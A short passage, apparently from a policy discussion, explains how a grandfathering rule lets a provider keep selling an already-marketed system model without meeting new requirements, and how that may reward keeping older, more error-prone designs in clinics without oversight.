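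A provider that has lawfully sold even one unit of a system before the deadline can also keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, unless it significantly changes the design. A provider could therefore save money by keeping an old design, even when a newer one would make fewer errors in clinics that have nobody to catch them.
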